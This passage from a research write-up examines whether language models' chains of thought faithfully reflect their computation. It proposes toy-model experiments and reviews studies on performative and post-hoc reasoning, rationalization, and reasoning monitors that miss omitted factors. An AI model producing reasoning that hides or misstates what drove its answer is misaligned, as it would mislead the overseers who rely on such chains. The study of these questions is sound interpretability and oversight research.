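| Cue that states the answer | gives the cue | gives the cue |

The cue serves as a control. Any difference between the two models on the cue would reflect how readily they take shortcuts, which is unrelated to how many steps they can do internally.

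The hypothesis ties rationalization to spare depth. Its prediction about needed chains is hard to refute if we can relabel cells after seeing the results. Suppose a two-layer model without a cue kept its correct answer after we altered the last product in its chain. We would first suspect a leak, and then that we had underestimated what the model can compute without a chain. Relabeling the cell as optional would make the result fit the hypothesis. The labels should therefore be final before anyone trains the chain models. The prediction fails if models in a needed cell then keep the correct answer on more than 5% of the altered chains.

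The part about optional chains is more likely to be wrong. There would be evidence against it if four-layer models could solve the problems correctly when asked to answer immediately, but still followed their altered products as closely as two-layer models at every noise level. Spare depth would then let a model skip the chain but not affect whether it learns to. The role of depth would also be in doubt if skipping depended on the number of parameters, so that two-layer models with d = 1,024 skipped the chain as much as eight-layer models with d = 512.

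A stronger claim is that extra layers make skipping more likely even among models that all have enough layers to skip the chain of thought. Wang and colleagues' five-layer model started skipping sooner than their three-layer model, but they compared the two at only one noise setting. At n = 4, we can raise the noise step by step and record the noise level at which models of each depth start skipping. Each comparison has to use a single input length, because longer prompts make the chain harder to skip.

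### Seeds and training time

Chance differences between runs are a serious problem, since they sometimes changed how Wang and colleagues' trained models answered. Most of He and colleagues' settings had three runs, but eight would be safer. The results should include the share of runs that skip the chain of thought, because an average skip rate of 50% could mean that every run skips it half the time or that half the runs always skip it.

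The per-token penalty needs a comparison condition with the same reinforcement learning but no penalty, which makes five conditions. Eight runs of each condition in each of the nine cells comes to 360 runs at a single width, plus 72 for calibration. If that is too many, the two- and four-layer models at n = 16 should come first.

Deep models also need longer training. If every model gets the same number of steps, an eight-layer model may seem to need its chain when it just hasn't finished learning to multiply. Training should continue until no-chain accuracy has stopped improving for some time. But accuracy can plateau and then rise again, so a few runs in each cell classed as needing the chain should continue for several times as long.

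### Rewarding only the answer

So far, apart from the per-token penalty, the models learn by imitating correct chains. A model trained this way can produce a tidy chain whether or not it has any use for it. A reward for the final answer doesn't directly depend on what the chain contains, so if the model still writes useful steps, it does so because they help it reach the answer.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, January 2026) proves that this can happen. In its chain identification task, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains of n points each, in any order, and then names a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It may write other points first, and its answer is the first point it writes that is the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 if the answer is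 correct and 0 otherwise.

Under standard conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one step for chains of every length. A one-layer model that writes can do it by following the links one at a time. It could also wander back and forth until it happens to reach the right end, and since the reward does not depend on length, this would earn just as much. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training nevertheless leads to the direct walk, provided that the data contain enough simple examples, meaning problems that start within a fixed number of steps of the end. If c is the share of simple examples, the time until every step is correct with probability at least 1 − ε is at most proportional to

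$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The trained model then also solves problems with more steps than it saw in training.

If the training set has no simple examples, so that every problem takes at least some fixed fraction of n steps, the model's behavior hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with n. This happens because an untrained model sometimes jumps to a random point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. On a long walk it almost certainly makes such a jump, so its expected reward is close to one half whatever it does at any single step, and it learns almost nothing from the reward. On a short walk it often arrives without a jump, so a better step noticeably raises its expected reward.

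The proof makes strong assumptions. The model has one layer with a simplified form of attention, only part of it learns, and it starts with a slight preference for moving forward. The theorem also requires every training problem to be either very short or long, a requirement that Ran-Milo and colleagues think is an artifact of the proof. In their experiments, one-layer models without most of these restrictions behaved as predicted. After training on walks of at most four steps, they solved every test problem of up to 11 steps, always by following the links.

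The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, on systems of equations. When trained only on the hardest problems, the model solved 52.9% of new problems of that difficulty. Training on all 15 difficulty levels raised this to 96.2%, and training on just the ten easiest levels still gave 91.6%. Training on only very easy problems was not enough.

The theorem applies when the model needs its chain of thought. We can't use it to predict what a model with enough layers to find the endpoint without one would do, because answering directly would earn the same reward. The task is also unsuited to studying rationalization because the answer is the point where the walk ends, so a model cannot finish a walk at one endpoint and then name the other.

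The A₅ design could fill this gap because it separates the chain from the answer. Models would first imitate chains for a while, as in He and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, and then get a reward only for correct answers. By analogy with chain identification, the training problems should include short products as well as long ones. But even the two-layer model can compute a product of four elements without a chain, so the short problems that help a model learn to reason in writing may also teach it to ignore what it wrote. We would have to test whether the model uses its chain at each length, and whether ignoring the chain on short products carries over to products of 64 elements, which two- and four-layer models should not be able to compute without one.

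## Whether the pattern holds in large language models

If large language models behave like the toy models, larger ones should need their chain of thought on fewer tasks. Tasks with many dependent steps should still require a chain, and misleading chains should appear mainly where the model could have answered without one. These predictions are hard to test cleanly because models of different sizes usually differ in depth, width and training at once.

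### Size and direct answers

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* provided the first evidence on size. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to a series of assistant models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, and counted how often each model's answers with and without a chain of thought differed. On six of the eight tasks, the model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer most often, while both smaller and larger models changed theirs less.

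Models at the two ends of this curve can give the same answer with and without a chain of thought for different reasons. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from a chain, probably because they could not yet reason in writing. The largest model could often answer directly, and it scored 96% on a set of easy school science questions with or without a chain.

The result was clearer for addition problems, in which the models had to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. For each kind of sum, matches were more common in larger models, and at any given size they were more common for easier sums. We would expect this if larger models could do more of the addition internally.

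*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison with three families of open models. In Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, matches again became more common with size. A family of models with at most 2.8 billion parameters showed the same rise and fall as the 2023 models, but with the turning point at one billion. These small models did not reliably beat guessing, so they can't have matched their answers by solving the questions internally, and they often just chose a certain letter more than others.

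To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer choices, asked again without a chain, and calculated

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{share of answers that match with and without a chain}}{\text{share of letters that stay the same after shuffling}}.$$

The normalized score correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74, compared with 0.025 for the plain share of matches). Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the normalized score is a good measure of faithfulness.

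However, the formula itself produces part of this correlation. For example, two models might never change their answers when they write a chain of thought on four-choice questions.

| | Matching answers | Same letter after shuffling | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Knows every answer | 100% | 25% | 4 |

Shuffling moves the right answer to a new letter three times out of four, so a model that knows the answers usually changes its letter, which makes the denominator small and the score high. The correlation with accuracy is therefore weak evidence against the 2023 result, but the letter preference is a real problem for that result.

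Accuracy without a chain of thought is easier to interpret. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* reports this accuracy, as a percentage, for two Qwen-2.5 models on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

| | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, chain | MATH, direct | MATH, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 28 layers | 23 | 91 | 17 | 84 |
| 32 billion parameters, 64 layers | 40 | 94 | 32 | 87 |

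The larger model solved many more problems directly, and the gain from writing shrank from 68 to 54 points on GSM8K.

In a similar comparison by He and colleagues, the gain from the chain of thought did not shrink as model size increased. They took four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, replaced their finished chains with filler, and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, a selection of competition problems, accuracy with filler ranged from 0.13 to 0.33 and was highest for the largest model. Replacing the chain lowered accuracy by 0.52 to 0.60 at every size.

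The two results are compatible. The Qwen-2.5 models already scored close to the maximum on GSM8K with a chain, so any improvement in direct answers had to narrow the gap. The models of He and colleagues still had room to improve with a chain. Adding the remaining and lost accuracy shows that their accuracy with a chain must have risen from around 0.7 to around 0.9. As models grow, they no longer need a chain for some problems, and they start to solve others with a chain that they couldn't solve before. The gain from a chain therefore depends on which problems are in the benchmark, and a constant gain doesn't mean that the same problems still need a chain.

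### GPT-6 Astra without a chain

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved much more. In September 2026, testers told it to answer immediately and checked that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. It solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 39% for the earlier GPT-5.5. It also correctly answered every question in a lookup task with up to ten hops, on which GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. Astra was still poor at some puzzles, scoring 31% on sudoku.

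A time horizon can summarize such results. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes without a chain of thought, but the uncertainty ranged from under a minute to about an hour. Astra's horizon is even harder to determine, because it scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks and there were too few long tasks for it to fail. The testers' estimate of 8 minutes to an hour assumes that Astra would score zero on ten hypothetical sets of longer tasks.

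Questions that combine facts show more directly how the number of steps matters. One example starts from a capital whose airport is named after an inventor. The answer is the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The capital can be identified in several ways, each requiring one more lookup than the last. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

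| How the question identifies the capital | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| By its position on a named river | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the river identified by a city on it | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with the city identified by a person born there | 20% | 0% |

Astra can do more lookups than Sol, but it also fails once there are enough of them. The last added step cut its accuracy by two thirds, while the difference between 70% and 62% could be chance with 50 attempts per question. In a toy model, the experimenter controls which facts the training data combine, but a commercial model may have memorized some pairs of facts as a single fact. The number of hops in a question is therefore only an upper limit on the number of lookups.

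More depth is one possible explanation for Astra's improvement. Press reports say Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would limit how many times layers could repeat, but it does not rule out repetition.

Astra may not have needed extra depth. The small adapter that Jin and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B raised the model's reach from about three lines to dozens without adding a layer, and training could have done something similar for Astra. Astra's results support the prediction that more capable models need fewer chains of thought, but they don't show what role depth plays as long as its architecture and training data are secret.

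### More steps in the same benchmark

We can test the second prediction by comparing problems within one benchmark that take different numbers of steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* does this for GSM8K, whose reference solutions mark each calculation. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored as follows.

| Calculations in the solution | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
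| Direct answer | 54% | 54% | 18% | 7% |
| With a chain | 98% | 95% | 92% | 93% |

(The last column has only 14 problems.)

Accuracy with a chain of thought hardly falls as problems get longer. If accuracy without a chain fell only because longer problems offer more chances for a mistake, and not because they have more dependent steps, accuracy with a chain should fall as well. The individual calculations are evidently easy for the model, and it has trouble only when it must do several without writing.

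The model might also have seen some of these problems in training. On a version of GSM8K with new names and numbers, the 32-billion-parameter model's direct accuracy fell from 40% to 30%, while its accuracy with a chain of thought fell from 94% to 90%. Memorization may therefore have helped the direct answers somewhat, but it cannot explain the advantage of the chain of thought, which grew from 54 to 60 percentage points on the new problems.

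This experiment is less clean than one with a toy model, for two reasons. A direct answer could be up to 32 tokens long, which leaves room for a short calculation. The number of calculations is also only a rough measure of serial demand, since some may not depend on each other.

Whole benchmarks are even harder to classify. The paper first assigned each benchmark to one kind of computation, such as following pointers or combining functions. When another language model classified the questions individually, its labels agreed only weakly with this assignment (kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, a chain of thought added at most 4.6 points. This is an average, so the chain could still have been essential for a few calculation problems among many questions that only require recalling a fact.

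### The A₅ task in words

He and colleagues avoided this mixture by giving language models the A₅ task from their toy experiments. They presented the 60 group elements as named orientations of an object. The prompt listed what each rotation does to every orientation, then gave a starting orientation and the rotations to apply. The model had to name the final orientation. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 200 problems at each length from 4 to 16 rotations.

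The largest model solved 62% of four-rotation problems and 29% of eight-rotation problems with its full chain of thought. Without a chain, or with filler in its place, no model exceeded 3% at any length, which is close to the 1.7% expected from guessing.

This agrees with the prediction, but the theoretical limit on A₅ can't explain the failures. The theorem concerns long inputs, and these language models failed with only four elements, although much shallower four-layer toy models can multiply about 30 without a chain of thought. The language models also did equally badly on the two control groups, Z₆₀ and A₄ × Z₅, whose products a shallow circuit can compute at any length.

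A more likely explanation is that the models treat all three groups as lookups in an unfamiliar table. Jin and colleagues found that pretrained models reliably follow only 1.4 to 3.6 lines of assignments, so four rotations may already be too many. Training on the task might change this, as it did for assignments.

A toy model's chain needs only four tokens for four elements, but the Qwen3 models began to benefit from a chain only when they could write at least 512 tokens. This matters for the comparison because a chain in ordinary language contains far more forward passes than explicit steps, and the model can use those passes for computation that the words do not describe.

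### Mathematics with the chain removed

The same paper tested current reasoning models on ordinary mathematics. Besides the drop of 0.52 to 0.60 on MATH-500, replacing the chain with filler lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 0.82 on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American competition for school students, and by 0.69 on the 2025 problems. Other ways of erasing the chain gave losses within 0.11 of each other. The pattern also held in 19 versions of Qwen3 models trained further by reinforcement learning, whether the reward was correct or random.

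No one knows the ceiling of these benchmarks, so the losses don't measure how much serial computation the problems require. The losses may also overstate the need for a chain of thought because, as in the toy experiments, the models have had little practice at answering after filler.

He et al. got more specific evidence by cutting off Qwen3-32B's chains of thought at different points on the 2024 AIME problems and forcing the model to answer from the part that remained.

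| Share of the chain kept | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 13% | 33% | 60% |
| Kept part already contains the answer | 16% | 38% | 68% |

The values in the first row were slightly below those in the second at every point. They would have been well above them if the model had computed the answers early without writing them down, so on these problems the model apparently could not give the answer much before writing it.

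Two further tests shuffled the chain. Shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.045, presumably because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain did, although the answer was still intact in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. He et al. attribute this drop to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order. But the model may instead have been unable to recognize the answer among the jumbled words.

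### Answers known before the writing starts

On easier questions, large models often have the answer early in their chain of thought. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at each point in the chain. They used a probe that read the answer from the model's internal vectors, a prompt that forced the model to answer at once, and a second language model that read the text so far and reported whether the first had settled on an answer.

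On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the reader of the text was. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues measured how fast the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose over the chain, then took the difference between the two rates. A difference near zero means that the text and the internal answer develop together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so this model's text lagged behind its internal answer even on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

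The probe's performance also varied with model size. On MMLU, it could predict the final answer earlier in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) than in smaller models trained to imitate it. In the smallest (1.5 billion), the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the chain. Results were similar for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the trend is not smooth.

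Boppana and colleagues call the early chains performative. In one example, the probe predicted the answer to a history question with more than 90% confidence before the model wrote anything. The model still wrote that it had to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

Such a chain can make the model seem more undecided than it is, but its contents may still be accurate, even if they are redundant in the toy experiments' sense. The chain may also check the answer, much as a student with a strong first guess might work through a problem and change the answer if the guess turned out to be wrong. The probe would still usually predict the final answer, because most first guesses wouldn't change.

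The chains give some support to this reading, since visible doubt was more common when the model was less certain internally. Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a sudden insight in 4.5% of steps in ordinary chains, but in only 2.0% of steps in chains where the probe was confident throughout.

### An early answer does not settle the outcome

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* measures how much a chain of thought improves accuracy and compares this with how well a probe predicts the model's answer before the chain begins. It covers five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no questions. The probes were almost perfect on anachronisms, where a chain usually added little accuracy, and weakest on logical deduction, where a chain helped most.

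The expected pattern reverses among the models on logical deduction. The chain helped Gemma 2 9B most, raising its accuracy from 65% to 90%, and its answers were also the most predictable (AUC 0.88). Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from its chain, and its answers were the least predictable (AUC 0.69). A probe can evidently fail for reasons other than useful reasoning in the chain, perhaps because a weak model changes its answer more or less at random while it writes.

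When the same study replaced finished chains of thought with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On the task about anachronisms, replacing them with a chain that argued for the wrong answer changed more than half of the answers in every model. The models didn't need their reasoning for this task, but they still followed bad reasoning when given it. Similarly, the toy models of He and colleagues depended on running totals they could have computed internally.

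A chain of thought can change a model's answers while barely improving its accuracy. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, writing a chain of thought raised accuracy on a set of logic questions only from 42% to 43%, but cutting the chain short changed the answer more often on this task than on any other except algebra. The model seems to have used the chain, but the chain corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

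*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* steered models by pushing their internal vectors towards the wrong answer, and the models sometimes invented facts to support it. In one chain of thought, a model justified a false answer by calling the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player. This is the paper's strongest sign of rationalization, because the explanations look made up to fit a decision.

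However, the researchers applied the push at every token the model wrote, so it acted on both the chain and the answer. The push may have made the model write the false fact, and the model may then have drawn the logical conclusion from that fact. To separate the push's effect on the chain from its effect on the answer, the researchers would have to push only before the chain begins, or remove the push before the model answers.

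The third prediction therefore holds only in part. Models more often have an answer before writing the chain of thought on tasks where the chain is optional, but they sometimes change it, and an early answer alone does not make the chain misleading.

### Needed chains that leave something out

Bürger and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against a simple link between needing a chain of thought and writing an honest one. They looked for factors that influence a model's answer without appearing in its chain, and kept only cases in which the model almost never gave that answer without writing a chain.

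In one task, a model chose among ten thyroid conditions on the basis of 22 facts about a patient. For each fact, Bürger and colleagues removed the sentence that stated it and compared how often the model made the correct diagnosis. If $p_1$ is the rate with the fact and $p_0$ the rate without it, they calculate

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

Suppose the model is right in 50% of its chains when the prompt gives the patient's sex and in 40% when it does not. Then R is 0.2, so at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses depended on that fact. The true share could be higher, because the fact may also have contributed to diagnoses the model could have reached without it.

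Another language model then read the chains and judged whether each one used the fact in its reasoning. Merely repeating the fact from the prompt did not count. If the chains use a fact at a rate below R, they must be leaving out some of its influence. In the example, if the chains used the patient's sex in 5% of correct responses, they would cover at most a quarter of the cases in which it influenced the answer.

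For Qwen3-8B, R was at least 0.19 for the patient's sex and 0.24 for an entry labeled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone). The chains almost never used either fact. In a second medical task, with 48 possible diagnoses, the chains left out much of the influence of sex and age. Each estimate came from thousands of chains, and the judge agreed with human labels about 94% of the time, so chance or misreading is unlikely to explain these results.

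### Four levels of necessity

To explain these results, Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels of what the chain is needed for. Each level includes the requirements of the one before. The table illustrates them with a monitor that checks whether a patient's age affected the diagnosis.

| Level | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. The model may be able to answer without a chain | The diagnosis is easy |
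| 1 | The model needs the chain to reach its answer | It must first convert the laboratory values, but can then take age into account in one pass |
| 2 | The model also needs the chain to process the factor | Age subtly shifts many judgments along the way |
| 3.m | The factor takes at least m passes in a row that are mainly about it | Working out what the patient's age implies is a long calculation |

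At Level 1, the chain of thought can be essential and still omit age, because the model can add the effect of age at the end without writing about it.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the two thyroid facts had influenced the answer separately at the end, rather than through the chain. They took chains written without the fact and found the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed. At that point they inserted the fact into the prompt, froze the chain's internal vectors, and gave the model a single pass to answer. If the fact could act separately this late, its effect should be about as large as usual. The effect was only about 7% of its usual size for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. They conclude that these influences work through the chain, which puts them at Level 2 or above.

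The conclusion is plausible, but the test may exaggerate the difference. By the chosen point, the model has already reached an answer from text written without the fact. It may be less likely to change its answer than a model that had the fact from the beginning. The low figures could therefore be partly due to the model keeping its earlier answer.

A model may also omit a fact without concealing it. Normal laboratory values can differ between men and women, and a model might apply the right range without saying why, as a doctor might. Bürger and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation, along with subtle bias and internal reasoning that never reaches the text. Such omissions are easy in ordinary language because a sentence like "this value is high" does not have to name everything that went into the judgment. The chains in the toy experiments do not allow this kind of judgment.

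The findings are consistent with the claim that a model can't rationalize an answer it could not have reached without its chain, but they show that the claim has a narrower scope than it seems to. Partway through the chain, the model may still reach a smaller conclusion in a single pass and then write a reason for it that leaves out what influenced it. Bürger and colleagues expect such omissions to disappear at Level 3.m once m is large enough, if training has not taught the model to hide or garble its reasoning. Their experiments do not reach that level.

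### A toy version of the levels

The A₅ design above has an omission of this kind. The chain stops one product before the answer, so the last move affects the answer but not the chain. Even if the input is long enough that the model needs the chain, the chain alone does not show the last move. This is Level 1, and it occurs in a model that works as intended.

An experiment on omitted influences would therefore have to control how many steps the influence takes. For Level 2, the prompt could contain a symbol that determines whether each new element multiplies the running product from the left or the right. The final product in one order does not determine the product in the other, so on long inputs the model has to apply the symbol at every step and cannot correct for it at the end. The symbol never appears in the chain, but a reader who checks the multiplication can work out what it was.

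For Level 3.m, the factor could be the product of a separate list of m elements, which the model must combine with the main product. With m = 16, as with the 16-element cue, a two-layer model should have to write out intermediate products for the factor too. A four-layer model could probably compute the factor internally without mentioning it, even if it needed its chain for a 64-element main input.

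Each label in the grid of depths and input lengths would then need a second entry. Whether the model needs the chain depends on the length of the main input for the answer, and on m for the factor. A monitor that looks for the factor needs a model too shallow to calculate the factor without the chain, however much writing the answer takes.
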